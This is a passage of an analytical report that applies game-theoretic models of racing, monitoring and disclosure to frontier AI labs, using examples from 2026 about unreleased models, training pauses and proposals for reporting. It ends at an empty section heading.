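If a time unit is one year, firms could sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 10 weeks at a hazard of 0.7, and up to about 32 weeks at 0.9. If it is two years, these limits double. Because the limits depend on the chosen time unit, they don't establish how quickly real firms need to detect a change of pace. But they show that a moderate increase in the hazard can let firms sustain pacing with a much longer lag, since a secret lead is worth less when the race that follows is more likely to end in disaster.

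In this version, a high hazard makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium for every lag, even when the hazard is very high, because each firm expects the other to race and neither can make the frontier safer on its own.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma also appears in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses it as the starting point for a model of rivalry between the United States and China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description is usually a mistake.

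In the essay's model, two sides each choose once whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side builds an AI it can control, it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. In every case where someone builds, there is a probability q that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides D. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, so that a side would rather pause with its rival than build alone, when

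q > W/(W + D).

The crossover is at 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows one side's expected payoff when W is 1 and D is 9.

| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Its rival builds alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

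With a 5% chance of doom, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better whatever the rival does, but with a 20% chance it is a stag hunt. The essay was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a side that had paused could not retaliate once its rival had secretly built a controllable AI.

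According to the essay, the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. But fear of losing still affects how much a side must trust its rival before pausing. With a 20% chance of doom, a side should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 62%. Just above the crossover, a side has to be almost certain that its rival will pause. So Ash's worry can still lead to racing in a stag hunt.

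Readers challenged the essay's payoffs in the comments. One pointed out that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use enormous resources for its own ends. Someone in charge of an AI project might also hope that superintelligence would save them from aging and death. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, the crossover rises to 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers, which would lower the crossover. Grace argues more generally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

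Another exchange concerned the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If the loser's AI could cause it too, each side would add to the danger by building, even when its rival was also building. If the risk were high enough, each side would do better to pause, whatever its rival did. Game theorists call this a harmony game.

The type of game also depends on the payoffs in other models. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries both incur a loss if either of them accelerates. Suppose being first is worth 80 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The country then gains 20 on average, before subtracting the loss, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the loss is below 20. Above 20, neither country benefits from accelerating alone, so holding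 back together is an equilibrium, although racing together is one too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give a different result when the leader has a large advantage. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries raced or both paused, and the loser gets nothing. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes risks.

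A trailing AI firm that speeds up after the leader slows down has not necessarily rejected restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing also starts with the leader waiting while the follower races, so an observer could not tell it from subversion until the follower caught up and either slowed down or kept racing.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a bigger disaster would not deter firms or countries once a race is under way. In the previous section's example, the firm that built AGI first expected −20 and each of the others expected −80. Multiplying the loss from a disaster by ten changes these figures to −740 and −800. Being first is still worth 60 more than being second, because the disaster hurts everyone equally.

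Tan assumes that the rival will keep accelerating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with such a rival should race too, so the two models give the same result in that case. They differ on whether a slowdown could change what the rival does next. If it could, the size of the disaster matters again, because slowing down together would avoid it.

How quickly firms detect each other's racing also affects which game they are playing. With a hazard of 0.7 and immediate detection, Fudenberg and Koh's firms are in a stag hunt, since pacing together is worth 0.400 to each and racing together 0.370. With a lag of 0.5 time units, a firm that secretly races while its rival paces gets 0.427, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms are in neither game, because both would rather race. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore implies that the danger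 is moderate and that firms can gain a worthwhile lead before their rivals respond.

A firm also needs less trust when it can respond to its rival. In the earlier example, a leader that waits loses only 0.005 if the follower races on, because it can resume racing once the follower catches up. With a lead of 0.1, it should wait if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will slow down. With a lead of 0.2 and a constant hazard of 0.9, that minimum rises to 48%, because the leader has more to lose.

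### How far the model applies to AI firms

The hazards in these examples are high. If racing would double both firms' profits every year and safety advances at half speed, pacing becomes an equilibrium only when racing carries at least a 29% annual risk of disaster.

Most public estimates by AI executives seem to be lower. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis "probably non-negligible". These are not yearly figures, but a 10% risk spread evenly over five years of racing would be a hazard of about 2% a year. At that hazard, firms whose profits could double every year would pace only if safety could advance at 97% of full speed or more.

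But a disaster would be much worse for the people who run these firms than losing their companies' profits. We can include this simply by treating a disaster as m times as bad as losing all future profits, which makes the hazard count m times as much. With a 2% yearly hazard and safety at half of full speed, pacing becomes an equilibrium when m reaches about 16. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would pace more readily if they took social losses into account.

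The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed could be wrong. Safety would advance faster if firms moved researchers and computing power to it from capability when they slowed down, but a slowdown could slow safety researchers' work if they need the newest models to make progress. With a constant hazard, the lower cutoff in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 if pacing raised g to 0.7, and rise to 0.7 if pacing reduced g to 0.3. When safety depends on effort, each firm may also leave the work to its rival, since both benefit from it.

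The model also leaves out the direct cost of development. Frontier AI firms spend heavily on chips and electricity, and a firm that could save some of that money by slowing down would have another reason to do so.

The proofs cover only two firms. If the hazard depends on the most capable firm, one firm that keeps racing is enough to undo the benefit of the others' restraint. Each extra rival therefore makes it less certain that every firm will hold back, as in the group experiments by Martínez-Martínez and Normann.

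### When firms disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues make similar assumptions about the cost of a disaster, and both papers list differing beliefs as a subject for future work.

Fudenberg and Koh's results still suggest that when two firms are level but disagree about the hazard, the less worried one determines how fast both go. Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.3. The less worried firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. The more worried firm knows this and can't make the frontier safer by slowing down alone, so it races too, and would do so even if it thought the hazard was 5.

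A worried firm with a lead may slow down briefly even if it expects its rival to race forever. If it thinks the hazard is 1.2, it will pace until the rival catches up and then start racing. With a lead of 0.1, the pacing lasts 0.2 time units. If it thinks the hazard is 0.9, it won't slow down at all.

Firms with smaller disagreements about the hazard can still show restraint. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.9 and the other 0.6, both prefer pacing together to racing together. But the less worried firm is more tempted to race in secret, so pacing lasts only if that firm expects to be detected within 0.09 time units. The more worried firm would keep pacing even if detection took 0.61.

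Firms that agree about the danger may still race if they don't know that they agree. A firm can't easily distinguish a rival that doubts the danger from one that is worried but expects everyone else to race. *Racing to Ruin* models a similar problem, in which each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster when trust is low.

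A worried firm may therefore achieve more by persuading its rival than by slowing down alone. If it could raise the rival's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, pacing would become possible. But the rival has reason to doubt the worried firm's evidence, because that firm would profit if the rival slowed down.

An accident that both firms saw for themselves might be more convincing. Tan argues that even serious accidents short of a global catastrophe would not stop a race, because the prize for winning would be just as large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident could make restraint possible by raising the less worried firm's estimate above 0.5, but the firms would still have to stop expecting each other to race.

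## What rivals can see of each other's progress

Rival firms can learn how advanced each other's models are (capability) and whether each firm has recently sped up or slowed down (pace). News about pace usually makes restraint easier to sustain, but news about capability can make firms in a close race more reckless.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risk when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. In their model, though, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model but add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. As before, each has a capability of up to μ and chooses a safety level s, and its performance, k, is its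 capability minus s. State 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 57% chance of winning when m is 3, 65% when m is 6 and 77% when m is 12. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier model, with enmity written as η.

The table compares three settings, using the values from Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration (a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9). The percentages are approximate.

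| Chance of disaster | Decisiveness 3 | Decisiveness 6 | Decisiveness 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States know no capabilities, even their own | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Each state knows only its own | 28% | 43% | 48% |
| Both states know both capabilities | 18% | 44% | 53% |

The race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low, but more dangerous when it is high. In this example, the switch happens at a decisiveness of about 6.

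When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are level cut safety sharply. If one of two level states lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, and the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it wins half the time. The gain and loss balance when s = 2/(mη). With a decisiveness m of 6, each state chooses a safety level of 0.37, and the chance of disaster is 63%. If one state instead has a lead of 1 in capability, it takes every precaution and still wins about 85% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 10%.

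When states know only their own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which expect to be behind and take more risk whether or not their rivals are close. Lower decisiveness reduces this danger slowly, but it quickly reduces the danger between evenly matched rivals because a small cut in safety no longer gains them much.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built faster. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival raced to match it. These cases fit the model,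 but one or two examples of each setting are too few to show how often it holds.

The risk also rises if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. If both sides' safety levels count equally, the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 48% with a decisiveness of 6 and no knowledge of capabilities. This is because part of the benefit of a state's caution now comes when its rival wins, and the state hardly values that part. Like Polborn's model, this version is closer to frontier AI.

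Like the other models in which firms choose only once, this one can't show what a firm gains by seeing whether a rival is holding back. Economists have studied that question mostly in cartels.

### Secret price cuts and false alarms

George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's main problem is detecting secret price cuts. Its members rarely see one another's actual prices, so they have to infer cheating from their own sales. Suppose a firm normally keeps 80 of its 100 regular customers each year, give or take four. If a rival wins over three of them with secret discounts, the firm can't distinguish the loss from bad luck, but losing 20 that way would reveal the cheating. Stigler thought collusion was easiest where officials opened sealed bids in public, because every firm then learned what the winner had charged, and hardest against large buyers, because a single secret discount could win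 a lot of business.

In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, firms see the market price but not one another's output. A low price could mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand is weak. The firms follow a version of the trigger strategy in which they all compete hard for a fixed number of rounds if the price falls below a certain level, then return to restraint.

The prisoner's dilemma from earlier in the report shows how this works. Each firm gets 3 per round if both show restraint, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose neither firm sees the other's choice, but both see an alarm that goes off 60% of the time if one firm races and 10% of the time if both show restraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, the firms can sustain restraint if they race for four rounds after every alarm, while three rounds would not quite deter cheating. Even if neither firm ever cheats,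 an alarm goes off after ten rounds of restraint on average, so the firms spend about 29% of their time racing.

Both firms know the alarm was false, because neither has a reason to cheat. They have to race anyway, since a firm that expected its rival to ignore alarms would start cheating. Better information reduces this waste. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2%, three rounds of racing would be enough to deter cheating, and the firms would race only about 6% of the time. Porter's 1983 study of an American railroad cartel in the 1880s found price wars that fit this account.

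An unexpectedly strong AI release could make rivals wrongly conclude that a firm is racing, when it just got a lucky result or did most of the work before it slowed down. Such a false alarm would also do more harm among AI firms than in a cartel, because firms can't undo a few months of racing the way they can undo a price cut.

In 2018 Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed that cartels can sometimes earn more when members can't see one another's prices and sales. They consider cartels in which each firm has a home market and the others stay out of it. A firm that can see conditions in its rivals' markets knows when and where cheating would be most profitable.

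Suppose cheating costs a firm 3 in future profits and gains it either 1 or 4, with equal probability, depending on demand in its rival's market. A firm that can see this demand will cheat whenever the gain is 4. A firm that can't see it expects to gain only 2.5, so it stays honest. AI firms could face a similar problem, because a firm that knows its rival has just paused a large training run knows when speeding up would win it the biggest lead.

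### How far two firms go before stopping

*Racing to Ruin* combines the problem of observing rivals with the danger of a shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that two firms advance at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop for good. Profits depend on both firms' technology in the same way as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and the hazard again depends only on the leading firm. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

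A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue while the proportional growth in its profit is higher than the hazard, and stop once the two are equal. This rule gives a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology goes. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, and the upper limit is the point where it would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same level of progress.

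In one example, firms compete for shares of a market, and better technology raises both a firm's share and the value of what it sells. The hazard starts at 0.2 per time unit and grows steadily. With moderately strong competition for market share, the formulas give a floor of 1.9 time units, where the hazard is about 0.43, and a ceiling of 3.5, where it is about 0.80. If technology didn't affect market shares, both limits would be 1.0. Competition can therefore push firms much further into danger, but only up to the ceiling.

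The ceiling holds because each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm at the ceiling knows that if it stops, its rival will have no reason to continue alone and will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that this also works with more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and that the last one left will want to stop.

If firms can resume after stopping, the ceiling no longer applies. The threat of resuming could then support an earlier stop, but it could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

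### The temptation to stop second

Firms usually get news about their rivals late. In the next version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random detection lag, and until then it can't tell whether the rival is still racing. The news is always true, but the firm doesn't learn when the rival stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a firm is slow to learn that its rival has started racing.

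A firm that stops first takes a risk, because until its rival finds out, the rival keeps gaining ground and the danger of disaster continues. In the main example, the hazard of disaster is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If current profit is 1 per time unit, a firm's future is worth 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops while its rival never does.

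If the average lag is longer than 15 time units, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, because neither gains by stopping first. With a shorter lag, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Fifteen units is a long time in this example, where a race would end in disaster after one unit on average. The limit is so long because the firms have so much to gain by stopping together that even a small chance of the other responding in time makes it worth stopping first.

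Each firm would rather stop second, because it can keep improving its technology until it learns that its rival has stopped. The firms may therefore race past the ceiling while each waits for the other. When firms can quickly detect that a rival has stopped, they gain little by stopping second, and the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag.

### Why faster news can make stopping harder

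Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The table applies their formulas to the same example.

| Average detection lag | Low trust: firms always race | Middle trust: stopping and racing are both equilibria | High trust: firms may stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 time units | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
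| 2 time units | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 0.5 time units | Below 8% | None | Above 8% |

With low trust, even firms that would be willing to stop never do, so disaster is certain. With middle trust, the firms can stop if each expects the other to stop at the same moment, but neither will stop first. With high trust, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is too likely to keep going.

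Faster detection can move the firms out of the middle zone and into the low one. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and both are expected to stop now. The firm can stop now or keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the rival does stop, stopping at once is worth 10, while waiting for confirmation is worth 4.1 when the average lag is 4 and 5.5 when it is 2. If the rival never stops, stopping leaves the firm 0.44 worse off than racing.

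With a lag of 4, the expected gain from stopping immediately is 8.3% of 5.9, or 0.49. The expected loss is 91.7% of 0.44, or 0.40, so the firm stops. With a lag of 2, the firm loses less by waiting and the expected gain from stopping immediately falls to 0.38, so it waits for confirmation. Its rival reasons the same way, and because neither stops, neither ever gets confirmation.

If the lag falls to 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A rival willing to stop too would learn of it soon enough to make the first firm's future worth 6.3, which is 5.1 more than racing forever. The expected gain is 0.42, again higher than the expected cost of 0.40. One firm can then stop first, and the other can follow once it learns of this.

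The recovery is weak at first. Just inside the high-trust zone, the model's upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race forever is 90%. With a lag of 0.5, that bound falls to 12% when trust is 20%, and to less than 1% when trust is 50%. Better monitoring therefore works best between firms that already trust each other somewhat.

The trust levels in the table are low because the example is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1 and the average lag were 2, trust would have to exceed about 38% before willing firms could stop at all. The model also assumes that a firm that stops can't secretly start again. A real firm might announce a pause falsely or keep to it only for a while, so its announcement would be less reassuring than the news in the model.

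### What AI firms can see in late 2026

AI firms can see one another's product releases and benchmark scores. They can also follow the construction of data centers and notice when senior researchers change jobs. They can't normally see a rival's unreleased models or how it divides its computing power.

For a while, a firm's releases were a reasonable guide to how capable its models were. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, competition had led companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so their employees learned little about capabilities before outsiders did. But OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months.

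By 2026 the gap between companies' unreleased and public models had become more important. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used "heavily" for its own work in August but didn't plan to release. The model was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In November more than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and were debating whether to stop releasing their best models altogether (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

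An unreleased model can also help its owner move faster. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI's model Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. A rival watching only releases would have noticed this acceleration late.

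Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. As progress speeds up, a delay of a few months covers a larger difference in capability, and preparing a model for the public takes work that a firm could spend on building the next one. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Some interviewees pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

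A slowdown can be as hard to see as a speedup. In August 2026, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments because it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis and that the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider measuring the electricity use of OpenAI's data centers would probably have missed the restriction.

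Rivals learn of many such changes only when the firm announces them. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed on August 26 that it had paused some training and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training of unreleased models. Most of that training had resumed by the time the company wrote about it. A rival willing to pause in response could have done so during OpenAI's pause, but would have learned of Anthropic's too late to match most of it.

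Frontier AI firms therefore know a fair amount about one another's capability but little about one another's pace. This discourages restraint if the race is close and decisive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has suggested that it may be both. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, he said that if the leading labs keep improving roughly in sync, the one with the most computing power will win in the end. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, public benchmark scores would make such a race more dangerous. Secret models make those scores a less precise guide to rivals' capability, which could reduce the danger between evenly matched rivals, but they also make a change of pace harder to detect.

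### What reports and outside evaluators could reveal

Reports of a firm's total computing power would show whether it was building capacity to race, but would have revealed almost nothing about the August restriction on Astra. To show a change of pace, a report would have to break down computing power by model and purpose. Even then, the categories could be ambiguous, since reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model safer, more capable or both.

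*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures about the models that firms use for their own research, including the models' benchmark scores, how long they work without human direction, and their share of internal computing. Benchmark scores would mostly reveal capability. A growing share of computing power or longer periods of unsupervised work would reveal more about pace, since they could mean that the firm was automating its research. But the proposed measure of computing power covers only the running of models, not their training, so it wouldn't show whether a firm had paused a training run.

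Charnock and colleagues also recognize that disclosure could make racing worse. If a firm publicly reported a large shift of computing power toward internal use, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own research. The researchers suggest giving sensitive figures privately to regulators or to outside parties bound by confidentiality agreements. Private reporting would avoid provoking rivals, but it would help them sustain tacit coordination only if someone told them whether the others were holding back.

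Existing rules provide little of this information. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what they should disclose about the models themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment could leave some internal systems outside the rules entirely.

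Reports also arrive slowly. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. If a firm changed pace just after a quarterly report, rivals would learn of it from the next one, 13 weeks later. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.7 and a time unit of one year, pacing could continue only if the lag were no longer than about 10 weeks. Monthly reports would meet that limit if firms prepared them quickly.

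Outside evaluators can check some of what firms report. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it judged that the model's ability to accelerate Anthropic's own AI research was in line with current trends, and said that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access for evaluations. But testing a model mainly shows what it can do. To learn how fast a firm is moving, evaluators would also need to see its training schedule and how it uses its computing power.

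Patel proposes barring firms from using a model to help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Rivals would then know roughly how advanced each other's research tools were, and no firm could use those tools to build a long secret lead. But firms would also learn when they were level, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model that knowledge makes a decisive race more dangerous. The 90-day wait might offset this by limiting how quickly a firm could act on what it learned.

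An evaluator inside a lab could instead confirm that a particular training run was still on hold, without revealing how capable the firm's models were. But Sugaya and Wolitzky's result suggests that rivals would then also learn when speeding up would gain them the most. This would therefore work better if evaluators monitored every leading firm and reported quickly when any of them resumed training.

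## How much the winner takes

A firm that speeds up in secret gains only what its lead is worth. If the leader of the AI industry took almost all the profits, even a slightly better chance of leading would be worth a great deal. If the firms behind it also did well, every firm would have less to gain by racing and more to lose in a disaster. Gan's model can quantify this effect, at least for an invented scenario.

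### What the winner gets and what every lab keeps

The model follows a few labs through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research throughout. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a stake B, the value of its business, and one lab also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership.

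Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth three times the stake. If the stake is 100, the winner ends up with 400 and each loser with 100. The prize share, π, is the prize as a fraction of the industry's total value. Here it is 300/600, or one half.

Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the decisiveness of the race. At a decisiveness of zero, the winner is random regardless of speed, and at very high values the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan's main value is 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level. The example is far from winner-take-all, since the losers keep a valuable business and even a lab with a long lead often loses the prize.

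### What a month of delay must be worth

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the time spent with existing models. Gan combines these effects into the "value of a month", the amount by which the total hazard over the takeoff period falls if all the labs take one month longer. If a month is worth 1%, a one-month delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1% of its current level, for example from 50% to 50.5%.

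If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all finish together. Slowing down then doesn't change any lab's odds of winning the prize, and the labs lose only by being paid later. At a discount rate r of 0.25% a month, another month of delay benefits the labs if it is worth more than 0.25% of the prize.

A lab deciding alone needs a much better reason to wait. If there is no catastrophe, each of three evenly matched labs can expect 200, its stake of 100 plus a one-third chance of winning 300. Finishing a month later lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points. That reduces its expected payoff by 5, or 2.5%, and discounting brings the loss to 2.75%. But its delay reduces only the hazard from its own models, which is a third of the industry's total. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about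 8.3%.

For N labs, the lost odds cost each one κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value per month, on top of r. Each lab's delay removes only 1/N of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, so the value of a month must reach

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. Of the 8.3% in the example, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 7.5 from the contest for the prize, and 0.5 from the hazard externality. The externality arises because each lab ignores the harm its speed does to the other two.

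### From 18 months to 69

The labs slow down until the value of a month falls to their hurdle. The table shows how fast they go in each case.

| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, half the decisiveness | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
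| Three labs, twice the decisiveness | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A smaller prize slows the labs in the same way as lower decisiveness, because the hurdle depends on the product of decisiveness (κ) and the prize share (π). If the prize were worth 100 instead of 300, the prize share would fall from one half to one quarter. Three labs would then use about 8% of their compute for capability research, just as they would if decisiveness were halved.

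The number of labs matters a lot because small changes in the hurdle have large effects on research. If adding a lab doesn't raise the industry's total hazard at a given pace, the hurdle is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, the hurdle barely changes, at 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Four labs would then each race slightly less than three would, but Gan finds that the total risk would still rise.

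Racing leaves the labs themselves much worse off. With a stake of 100 and a prize of 300, Gan's formulas give each of the three labs an expected value of about 48 if they race and about 159 under the common rule. But if one lab broke the rule and used 7.7% of its compute for research, it could expect about 270, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Gan's model, like the others with a one-time choice, excludes tacit coordination. It measures how strong the temptation to cheat is, but can't show whether the threat of a response would outweigh it.

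### Restraint by one lab, open findings and the accord

If one lab follows the common rule alone, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three labs followed it. By Gan's formulas, the lab's own expected value falls from about 48 to 38, while each rival's more than doubles, to about 101.

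Gan shows that when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others speed up if the prize is worth less than N(N − 2) times the stake. With three labs, the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio in the main example, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. With four labs, the threshold is 8, so a prize worth three times the stake would lead the others to speed up.

Labs could also remove the contest by publishing every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the labs and add to a hazard they all face in full. In Gan's model, this slows them to the pace of the common rule without anyone setting a limit. But a lab that published six months late would keep a six-month lead, which would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Labs could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they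 published.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so the racing hurdle stays the same. Its audits could still make the race safer if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort, a common rule on speed would bring the risk down to 4%.

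### How much depends on the assumptions

These figures follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing labs would use half of their compute for capability research, and then chooses the decisiveness that makes this the equilibrium. At that research share, the hazard assumptions make a month worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the remaining 7.5%. Nobody has measured that figure in the AI industry.

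How much of the danger the contest explains also depends on which cause is removed first. If the contest is removed first, so that speed no longer affects the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first starts to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The two shares average 65%. Each cause magnifies the other, because a lab that ignores most of the harm it does will take more risk for the same prize.

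The contest explains less of the gap when the risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%. At that risk, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times.

In the model, no level of decisiveness makes labs settle on a 50% research share if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The model leaves out labs' revenue from customers during takeoff, which would give them another reason to keep some compute out of research.

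Even so, the example shows that a race can be fierce without being winner-take-all. All three labs race, even though the losing labs keep a quarter of what the winner gets and a year's lead is far from decisive. Each lab's incentive to race depends on how much an extra month of lead adds to its expected profit.

### Would the leader in AI take everything?

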